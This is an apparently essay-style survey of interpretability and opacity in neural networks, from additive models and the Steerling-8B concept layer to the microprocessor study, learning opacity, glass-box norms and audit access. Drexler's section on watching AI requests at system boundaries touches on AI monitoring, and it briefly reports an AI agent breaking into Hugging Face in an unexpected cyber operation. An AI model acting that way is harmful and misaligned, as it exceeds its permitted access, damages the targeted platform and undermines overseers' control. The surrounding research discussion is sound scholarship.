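Anyone can see how the model treats arrests. Going from none to three adds 1.3 to the score at every age.

As the words "at every age" imply, one input can't change the effect of another, which is the model's main weakness. An additive model therefore can't compute XOR, and neither can a single unit, because the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding a function of both inputs would solve the problem, and people could still plot it as a surface, but with 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs to consider.

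The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in themselves, not black boxes explained afterwards. LIME, which Creel discusses with the example of medical diagnosis, is one method for explaining a black box. It feeds the system inputs close to the case in question and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

The XOR network shows how this can mislead. Its output is 0.4 for both (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), but a small increase in either input raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. An explanation fitted around the first point would be correct there but would get the direction of each input's effect wrong around the second. A readable model avoids this problem because people read the model that makes the decision, not a separate explanation that could be wrong.

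Critics of Rudin's position often reply that simple models are less accurate, but that depends on the data. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), simple glass box models can match neural networks on some structured data, such as tables of statistics, but not on images or text. That makes sense for additive models, since no single pixel makes an image more or less likely to show a wolf by a fixed amount. Even with images and text, a simple model can help people find errors in the data before they train a larger one.

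People can also do without readability if they can check the results in other ways. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods for making images of black holes as long as independent methods confirm the results. This works less well for courts, because if a judge keeps someone in prison over a high risk score, nobody can find out whether that person would have offended again if released.

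A readable model can also have inputs whose meaning is unclear. The curve for earlier arrests in the invented model is easy to read, but an arrest record reflects both what a person did and how the police behave. As Creel notes, the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race in the United States, so risk scores that use arrests carry this bias into sentencing. To find the problem, one has to know how people collected the data, because neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal it.

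### Readers who miss the mistakes

In a 2018 study of how non-experts use machine-learning tools, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, found that a transparent model can make it harder for people to detect and correct the model's mistakes. MIT Technology Review describes this as information overload. Even so, Vaughan told the magazine that she largely agrees with using glass box models whenever the stakes are high.

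In a later study, Vaughan's team found that experts had trouble too. The team gave eleven AI professionals at Microsoft a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census, along with two popular tools that chart what a model relies on most. The tools sometimes helped them notice missing values in the data, but more often the participants misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some could not say what the charts showed. They became more willing to deploy the model, even when they felt that something was wrong and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion.

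Eleven people from one company is a small sample, and these tools summarised a model, whereas Rudin wants people to read the model itself. Still, the 2018 result was about transparent models, so the problem isn't limited to explanations added later. A regulator who requires a glass box model should also test whether the people using it catch its errors.

### Language models with named concepts

An additive model over individual words would make a poor chatbot. Guide Labs, an AI company, has tried to keep the additive form while changing what the model adds up. Its language model Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters. A transformer processes the text as usual and produces a list of numbers h at each position. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe an extra layer that splits this list into three parts before the model chooses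 a word:

h = k + u + r

Here k is the sum of contributions from named concepts, u is the sum from concepts the model formed without names, and r is the remainder. Each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits into the same three parts. Suppose a concept called "court proceedings" adds 2.5 to the score of the word "judge" at full strength. If the concept is active at 0.8, it contributes 2.0 to that score, and switching it off while leaving everything else unchanged would lower the score by exactly 2.0.

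The split is exact only because the layer calculates r by subtracting k and u from h, so the three parts must add up to h whatever the concepts are. One could split the numbers in any network this way, using random directions. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the output depended mostly on r, the split would be exact but "practically vacuous". *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) announced the design with an output that received only k + u, so everything had to pass through the concepts. The later version adds r as a third channel, and its developers sometimes drop r during training to discourage reliance on it.

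By their measure, k and u together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which greatly outnumber the named ones. If the named concepts contributed 1, the unnamed ones 8 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, even though named concepts contributed only 10% of the total.

The names come from a largely automatic process. A language model attached about 500 million tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. Software then grouped similar tags, and the language model wrote a name for each group. After merging duplicates and adding some labels for things like tone, Guide Labs had 33,732 named concepts and trained Steerling-8B to predict which of them occur in each passage.

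To test the names, the researchers gave nine people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. The participants reported a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and an incoherent or noisy list in 17%. Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of related but different concepts scored 2.72 or less.

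This is decent evidence that most of the names describe something in the text, but it doesn't show that the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests. To check that, the researchers asked a language model to compare each concept's name with the words whose scores the concept raises most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept might also hold information its name doesn't cover, as in the paper's example of a concept called "sports" that also holds information about gender. The calculation of its effect would still be correct, but a person reading the name would misunderstand what had influenced the output.

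Building a model to be readable appears to reduce its performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer takes up about 4% of the model's parameters. In smaller models trained for comparison, all four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved with more computing power. Three of them measure things the training itself rewards, so the improvement mainly shows that the training method keeps working in larger models.

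If the named concepts control the model's behaviour, changing them should correct its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* in March 2026, before the technical paper came out. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent help. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger. The best of the main settings, oddly, was to switch these concepts off. The model then caught 17 of the cases it had missed but lost 25 of those it had caught. Switching off random concepts gained 26 and lost 29, and the difference between switching off the chosen concepts and random ones was not statistically significant.

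That is a poor result for a model whose concepts are supposed to offer direct control, but the experiment is a limited test of the design. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the library is medical, so it may have lacked suitable concepts for some dangers. They also replaced the activations in the concept layer directly, so they didn't test the August paper's method, which adds a concept's direction at several earlier layers and adjusts the strength for each concept.

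Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that humans can understand the entire model. The concept layer comes after the transformer, so it can show that the concept "court proceedings" contributed to a word, but not how the transformer detected that concept. Steerling-8B can also search about 11 billion passages of training text for those most similar to what it has just written. Its developers say these matches show similarity, not causation, since a close match doesn't show that the model would have written anything different without that passage.

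## The argument that a network is understood through how it is made, 2017 to 2026

Many neuroscientists hope to understand the brain once they can map its connections and record all its neurons simultaneously. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this hope on a computer chip. They had complete data on the chip, and engineers already know how it works, so they could check whether the usual methods of neuroscience led to the right answer.

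### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. The Visual6502 project had removed the casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. The photographs missed another 1,018, which the team inferred from the rest of the circuit. With this wiring diagram, a simulator can calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each one ran for ten seconds after starting up.

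Neuroscientists often try to learn what a part of the brain does by damaging it and observing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip, jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
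| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two digits, and different games depend on these circuits in different ways. Nobody could have designed a transistor specifically for Donkey Kong or either of the other two games, because the 6502 went on sale in 1975, before any of the three existed.

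Measurements of activity were just as misleading. Neuroscientists call a neuron "tuned" to a feature, such as the angle of a line, if its firing rate depends on that feature. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor as firing whenever it switched from off to on, and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in producing it. The tuning probably came from differences between the stages of a game.

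Some methods did find real features of the chip. A technique that summarises the activity of all the transistors in six patterns detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A statistical test of which regions influence each other correctly found that the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. When the chip was running the game Pitfall, the same test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

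None of the methods produced the account that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for instance to add two stored numbers. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Individual transistors hardly matter in this account, but most of the methods looked at them one by one or averaged over a whole region. The games also use many circuits at once, which makes it hard to work out what a transistor does from the effects of damaging it. Jonas and Kording thought that a program that repeated a single operation would have given clearer results, and that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They acknowledged that they had used classic methods naively, and they blamed the approaches rather than the chip for the poor results.

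*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the criticism to current methods for reading neural networks, including activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another. The comparison is partly fair, because researchers use both patching and damage to infer a part's role from what happens when they interfere with it. But they can test such inferences. The claim that a chip had a Donkey Kong transistor could have been tested on a fourth game, and Jonas and Kording thought findings of this kind were unlikely to carry over. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends this sort of check for every method and argues that neural networks are a better testing ground than a chip. Their units are more like neurons, and because nobody knows beforehand how a trained network works, researchers can't steer their analysis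 towards the answer they expect.

### The case for studying the recipe

The 6502 had designers, so there was a design to recover. A trained network may have nothing comparable. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, concluded that people should look for understanding elsewhere. Their argument has six steps:

1. The code that defines and trains a network is short, and people understand it. For a network that recognises objects, fewer than 100 lines are enough.
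2. Most of what a trained network knows comes from the world, through the training data. Training stores it in millions of weights.
3. The world is full of particulars that compress poorly.
4. So any description of the weights that is short enough for a person to grasp will leave out much of what makes the network work.
5. At least so far, people have needed a compact description to understand something in a meaningful way.
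6. So, for now, people should seek understanding in the architecture, the objective and the learning rule.

Step 3 uses balloons as its example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that knows about balloons has to store them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things. A 2017 post on the blog Bayesian Investor had already attributed the difficulty of understanding trained networks mostly to the complexity of the information they encode, and compared the networks to the tax code.

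Lillicrap and Kording also report some experimental evidence that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. Even these compressed networks were not meaningfully readable.

Step 5 fits many people's idea of a good theory. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that Newton's theory was barely more accurate about the planets than Ptolemy's, but it covered orbits, falling apples and the tides with a single law. To predict where Mars will be next year, an astronomer also needs a short list of facts: where the planets are now and how fast they are moving. The corresponding list for a neural network includes all its training data, and only a computer can derive a prediction from it.

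Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the training data in any straightforward sense, because a person who heard a description of every image and label would still not grasp the whole. The glass box claim relies mainly on knowing that data, so their argument supports it less than it first seems to. People can still know particular facts about the data, for example that all the wolves in the images stood in snow.

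### Tic-tac-toe, Go and the size of a description

Lillicrap and Kording explain compressibility with two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge how good a position is. They estimate that Go has 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 possibilities for each. A rule that eliminated half of these would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. People have tried for centuries to distil Go into instruction books, with little success by the standard of the best programs, and the networks that play it well reflect the game's complexity.

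The number of possible games can't be the whole reason, however, because a huge game can have a simple solution if it has the right structure. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With two heaps of 3,000 counters each, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible games. Yet the second player can always win by taking as many counters from one heap as the opponent has just taken from the other.

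The case for Go being incompressible therefore rests mostly on nobody having found a short description. That is some evidence, given how many people have looked, but a student of Nim who hadn't noticed the rule would be in the same position. The balloon example is stronger, because we have a positive reason to think facts about balloons don't follow from anything simpler. But it covers only part of what a network does. A language model needs a large store of facts, but its methods for looking them up and combining them could be much simpler than the facts.

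### The same programme for brains

Lillicrap and Kording were mainly interested in the brain, which also learns from a complicated world. They argued that if learning fills the brain with incompressible detail, neuroscientists should ask how it learns to work instead of how it works. The instructions for building a brain contain much less information than what it later learns to do, since human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits and much of that is redundant.

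Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had earlier suggested that the brain optimises cost functions, or measures of error, which differ between brain regions and change as a person develops. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Richards, Lillicrap and 30 others, including Kording and Lindsay, proposed that neuroscientists adopt this approach and describe brains by the three components that AI developers choose: architectures, objective functions and learning rules.

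*Beyond the reducing valve* describes more recent work in this tradition as adding training data as a fourth component. It also mentions a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. This makes the programme harder to carry out, because a good match with brain data does not reveal which recipe the brain uses. Finding that recipe would be a great discovery for a neuroscientist. AI developers start with the recipe, since they wrote it, and the open question for them is how much follows from it.

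### Two networks from one recipe

A recipe can explain why a network works without explaining what this particular network does. XOR again provides a small example. The XOR network from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, which works by counting, fits on one line:

counting network: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here is another network with the same architecture:

difference network: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

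One of the network's hidden units is positive when x₁ is larger and the other is positive when x₂ is larger, so the network outputs the absolute difference between the inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Counting network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

Rescaling the counting network changed its weights but not its behaviour. These two networks agree on all four training cases but behave differently on other inputs.

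The training objective doesn't favour either of them, because both have an error of zero. The usual learning rule doesn't either. It changes each weight w according to

new w = w − ε · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the error and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. If L is the squared difference between the output and the target, then

∂L/∂w = 2(output − target) · ∂output/∂w.

This is zero whenever the output is correct, so training would leave both networks unchanged. The kind of solution that training reaches depends on the random starting weights. More hidden units allow even more solutions. A network with four hidden units could contain both solutions and output p times one solution's output plus 1 − p times the other's. It would still be right on the training cases, but its output for (2, 0) would be 2(1 − p), which can be any number, depending on p.

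Someone who favours the recipe can reply that developers often add a penalty for large weights to the objective. The squares of the weights and biases add up to 10 in the counting network and 6 in the difference network, so the penalty would favour the difference network. Rescaling could reduce the 10, but not below 9. This is a good reply because it shows that knowing the recipe more exactly can settle questions that the data leave open. But it requires knowing which solutions a recipe tends to produce, and for a large network nobody can work that out with such a short calculation.

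People constantly give language models prompts that weren't in the training data and expect sensible answers, so (2, 0) seems a fair test even though XOR is only defined for inputs of 0 and 1. Gyges observes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that nobody can read the training code and determine which poem a model will write. Knowing that the data contained poems about bees explains why the model can write one, but not how.

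Looking inside the two XOR networks would distinguish them without any new inputs. If the second hidden unit is forced to 0, the counting network gives 2 for (1, 1), while the difference network still gives 0. But looking inside a network can also support more than one explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and examined all its possible subnetworks. Many of these computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the researchers could interpret the units of a single subnetwork as logic gates in several consistent ways. When they tested two different algorithms by altering activations, both matched the same network perfectly.

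So someone can know how a network was trained without knowing which network resulted, or know the network itself and still be unsure which description of it is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one might settle for any explanation that allows prediction and control. Such an explanation would be enough for understanding in the wide sense, as long as people test it on the cases they care about.

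### Whether anyone understands the training

The first step of Lillicrap and Kording's argument is that people understand the training code. They certainly know what each line does, but they may still not know what will happen when it runs. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a formula from population biology:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

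Anyone can follow it, but after ten steps a starting value of 0.51 becomes 0.53049, while a starting value of 0.52 becomes 0.99577.

Stein and Raidl use the term *learning opacity* for the lack of understanding of how weights change during training. It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it also covers questions such as why training sometimes stalls. Stein and Raidl give three reasons why learning opacity persists even when researchers have the code, the data and a record of every weight.

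How developers choose a network's random starting weights can have a large effect on how well it learns. In one experiment, changing only the range of the random numbers altered the error on new examples by up to about 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned when it started with one set of weights but not when it started with a set that had a different spread.

During training, the change to one weight can also depend on the other weights. For example, in a network whose output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, the learning rule changes v₂ in proportion to 2(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ − target)·h₂, so changing v₁ alters the next change to v₂, and vice versa. In a large network, each step for one weight can depend on all the others, which makes it very hard to find a formula for the whole training process.

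Tiny differences in the training data can change a network's predictions. Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 study in which a change to a single training image, too small for a person to see, flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict a network's behaviour from its training data. But the change was adversarial, meaning that somebody had picked it for its effect, so the study doesn't show that an ordinary change to one image would matter so much.

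According to Stein and Raidl, researchers cannot foresee the main effects of a recipe without running it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) used a similar test, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman. Researchers know an artificial network's connections, learning rule and entire training history. The test is whether they can use this knowledge to say anything about the network's behaviour without simulating it in detail.

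Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think that they increasingly can. They stress that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and they regard the main obstacle as complexity, not opacity. This sounds like a contradiction of Stein and Raidl but is partly a difference in terms, because Stein and Raidl also trace learning opacity to complexity. The real disagreement is about what lies behind the complexity. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible, because removing its sources would fundamentally change how networks learn. Simon and colleagues expect to find regularities, and give five kinds of evidence:

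- Mathematicians can fully solve some simplified cases of learning.
- Training becomes easier to analyse in the limit of extremely wide or deep networks.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities, such as how performance improves as networks and datasets grow.
- Researchers can separate the effects of many training settings and study them individually.
- Different networks often show the same behaviour.

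Learning mechanics is a hoped-for theory that would describe a network's overall quantities instead of every weight, much as physicists can predict a gas's pressure without following every molecule. This is a fairly good answer to the suspicion that networks are irreducibly opaque, since averages can be stable even when the details are sensitive. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right level of detail.

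Simon and colleagues also concede that current understanding of deep learning is primitive and that developers found most of their training methods by trial and error. So the first step of Lillicrap and Kording's argument holds for what the code does, but much less for why it works. Even an exact law for average error would not show whether a classifier had learned to recognise wolves or snow.

### Useful descriptions that leave things out

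Lillicrap and Kording also considered the comparison with a gas, and rejected it for trained networks and brains. They argued that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. A short description of a brain therefore couldn't do what the brain does. But a description can be useful without replacing the system. "It takes snow as a sign of wolves" leaves out nearly everything needed to build an image classifier, yet it explains a whole class of mistakes and suggests how to correct them.

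Much of the dispute comes from the standard Lillicrap and Kording set. They wrote that a useful "intermediate language" for describing networks would let people write a powerful image recogniser without training it. By that standard, a person understands a trained network only if they could have built it by hand. Engineers meet the standard for the 6502 microprocessor, but few people meet it for anything in biology. The wide definition of understanding requires only the ability to explain, predict and usefully change a system.

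They still left room for partial descriptions. They granted that a simplified model of how the brain controls eye movements might well help to predict those movements, and that people may one day find an intermediate language or understand a network trained on ImageNet. They also said that doing so might be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof. They said explicitly that their advice to study the recipe was for the present.

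Lindsay draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. Not every network is guaranteed to have a satisfying description, but Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all the weights and activations. That is a modest expectation, since a description could be a thousand times shorter than such a list and still be far too long to read.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls a related idea explanatory optimism and treats it as a conjecture that interpretability researchers usually leave unstated. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues, by contrast, that complex systems do not easily reduce to simple mechanisms.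 These arguments do not settle how compressible real networks are, which people can only find out by trying to compress them.

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a large network that predicts how neurons in a visual area of the macaque brain respond to images, then looked for much smaller networks that also predict these responses. A news report puts the reduction at 1,000-fold (*Shrinking an AI Vision Model 1,000-Fold*, 2026). The small models were simple enough to study in detail. In one that responds to dots, the researchers found a mechanism that other scientists can look for in real neurons. Strong compression also worked for two other visual areas.

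These results count against the view that a good model of the visual system must be too big to understand, but each compact model covers the responses of only one neuron. A monkey's visual system has many millions of neurons, so even a short description of each would add up to a very long description of the whole. Lillicrap and Kording could be right about the whole system, even if many of its parts are readable.

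## Judging an unread system from outside, 2018 to 2026

People who can't read a network can still find out how it was trained, why it was built, what information it can use and how well it has worked so far. Banks, hospitals and regulators often care more about the last three than about how it was trained.

### A system as a set of choices

Kroll (2018) argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error. Somebody decided which problem the system should solve, what would count as success, and that the result was good enough to use. Other people can examine those decisions even if the mechanism is obscure.

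Kroll borrows two terms from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule ("positive even numbers below 10") or by a list (2, 4, 6, 8). *Intensional* understanding of a system comes from its design: what it is for, how it works and why its makers rejected the alternatives. *Extensional* understanding comes from the record of its inputs, outputs and consequences.

Aircraft engineers, for example, start from properties that must always hold. One is that moving a cockpit control moves the matching surface on the wing, so they fit several actuators so that the surface still moves if one fails. Kroll would have lenders review their models in a similar way. A network might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject a model that relies on them. Design documents can show whether the network receives photographs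 of borrowers. If it does, the reviewer still has to test whether it uses their clothes.

Kroll's example of extensional understanding is an audit of COMPAS, the program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. Some invented numbers show how:

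| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and arrested again | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high-risk but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings among people not arrested again | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In both groups, two thirds of the people rated high-risk are arrested again, so the rating means the same thing for each. Yet among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are four times as likely to have been wrongly rated high-risk. We can find this disparity in the outcomes and explain it from the design requirement without reading the program, but we can't learn from them how COMPAS calculates its scores. Doboszewski and Elder report Cynthia Rudin's criticism that ProPublica's own model reproduced COMPAS's results without showing that COMPAS worked the same way.

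Kroll makes a strong case that developers can't use opacity as an excuse, and calls it malpractice to release a system without knowing whether it suits its purpose. But this is mainly an argument about responsibility. People can know why a developer thought a network was good enough and still not know what it will do next, so Kroll also wants developers to keep measuring how their systems perform.

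### Opaque parts in a clear structure

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler expected neural networks to remain opaque and looked for ways to control them at their boundaries. A network can use only information that it received in training or at run time, or that it can infer. No network, however capable, can work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. A message from one network to another can't contain information the sender didn't have, even if the message is in a code that nobody can read.

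People can also monitor the requests a system makes. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production by calling on other AI services. Requests about cooking and delivery would be unremarkable, but a request about making neurotoxins should set off an alarm, even if nobody knows what led to it.

These limits are most informative for narrow systems. Drexler expected a system to reliably lack abilities far from its task, so a vision system would not be able to prove theorems. A language model trained on much of the internet has information about almost everything, so its training data rules out few abilities. Its developers have to rely more on limiting what it can reach while it runs, and such limits can fail. In July 2026 an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests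 Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the break-in as the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

### A glass box around a mortgage system

Aler Tubella and colleagues set explicit rules at the boundary. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a value, such as fairness, and decide whose point of view matters.
2. Translate it into norms of the form "X counts as Y in context C".
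3. Turn each norm into a requirement on the system's inputs or outputs.
4. Observe the system and check whether it meets the requirements.

Their example is a system that decides on mortgages. Fairness could mean fairness between the bank and its customers, between one customer and another, or over time, so that the bank doesn't change its policy overnight. The bank also has to respect privacy. Here are three of their norms, with a way to check each:

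| Value | Norm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between bank and customer | Grant the loan if monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income | Look for refusals below 30% |
| Fairness between customers | Give the same decision to people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes are within $100 and whose loans are within $5,000 | Compare decisions on similar customers |
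| Privacy | Use only information that the customer also gives the tax agency | Keep all other data out of the system |

Within these limits the system can make any decision. The first norm forbids some refusals, but the bank may still lend above 30%, for instance to someone rich enough to have plenty of money left after the payments. The decisions could come from simple rules or from a neural network, in which case the glass box surrounds a core that nobody can read.

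Writing the norms down makes their problems visible. Suppose three people of the same age want the same loan, with payments of $900 a month. The first earns $3,050 a month, so the payments are 29.5% of income and the bank must lend. The second earns $2,980, so the payments are 30.2%. The bank could refuse under the first norm but not under the second, because the two incomes are only $70 apart. The third earns $2,900, within $100 of the second, so the bank must lend again. With enough customers in between, it would have to lend to people who clearly can't afford the payments. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer their norms only as illustrations, and a bank could discover this conflict before building anything.

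Values can also conflict. In another of their examples, a couple can afford a loan today but expects a baby, after which their income will drop by a quarter. Payments that take 28% of their income now would then take about 37%. The privacy norm means the couple doesn't have to tell the bank about the baby.

The checks also need to be quick and easy to run. Checking the 30% norm requires only one application, but comparing similar customers requires a record of many decisions and a definition of "similar", which can itself be biased.

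A glass box of this kind supports limited predictions. If the bank blocks every decision that breaks a norm, a customer whose payments would be 25% of income can be sure they won't be refused. A customer at 35% can't predict the decision from the norm, and the norm never explains why the network decided as it did. The method would also be harder to apply to a chatbot. "Never give dangerous medical advice" is a reasonable norm, but only another language model could check it across millions of conversations, and nobody can fully read that model either.

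### The link between a model and the world

Scientists usually want to understand a disease or a star, not the network they use to study it. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on this kind of understanding is weak evidence connecting the model to the world, called *link uncertainty*, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

The argument starts with a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two types of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though each coin would accept being in a local minority. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or moves coins by hand. Everyone could follow the model, but at first it explained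 no actual city, because nobody had evidence that such preferences influenced where people moved. Studies about twenty years later provided limited support.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Deep Patient** learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 illnesses, including schizophrenia. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network partly relies on doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link to the causes of disease is uncertain.
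- **A skin cancer network** classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the link is strong, and the network can help them explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- **A face recognition network** tried to tell which of two people on a dating site was gay. With five photographs of each person, its accuracy was 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose. The link to that theory is very weak.

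The three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so opacity can't explain the difference. That seems right, but reading the networks might still add some understanding. Deep Patient's link to disease is uncertain partly because nobody knows which features of the records it relies on. Sullivan accepts that knowing only a model's inputs and outputs would provide little understanding, and recommends tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

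Sullivan's conclusion also differs from the glass box claim, which is about the network's own behaviour. A dermatologist can learn about melanoma from the skin cancer network without being able to predict which moles it will get wrong.

### Black holes and opaque methods

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data has large gaps, so many different images fit the same observations, and astronomers need algorithms to choose between them. The work is slow, and the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 published in 2024 used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder give conditions for trusting a method that astronomers can't read. Its training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and its users must keep track of possible biases. They must also test it in a domain they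 already know from other methods, and beyond that domain its results must agree with those of independent methods.

In a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope pictures, people could check a neural network's findings without reading the network, because they could look at the pictures themselves. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these classifications to train the network. It then found 2,487 more possible trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. These checks measure false alarms but not how many trails the network missed.

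PRIMO, a method for sharpening black hole images, is a harder case. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced an image of the black hole in M87 that was twice as sharp as before. Doboszewski and Elder don't trust the extra detail because there is no independent way to check it. They worry more about the simulations than about the learning method, which isn't a neural network. Such simulations have trouble with Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers compared their models of it with 11 observed facts, and no standard model matched them all. Six alternatives did at first, but each failed at least one test in longer simulations. The astronomers can't tell whether the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods are at fault.

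This largely supports Sullivan, because the most serious doubt is about the link between the simulations and the real black hole. But it also shows that opacity matters once a method fails, because people then need to know what to repair. Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar problem in cosmology. A network estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an error of up to 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and its opacity made it hard to tell why.

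### What auditors can do with different kinds of access

An outsider who wants to check a company's AI system depends on what the company discloses. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare four kinds of access:

| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs they choose | Run standard tests and try to provoke failures |
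| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use it to search for failures |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Search for failures more efficiently, uncover hidden abilities and try to read the network |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results | Trace problems to the data or methods and design better tests |

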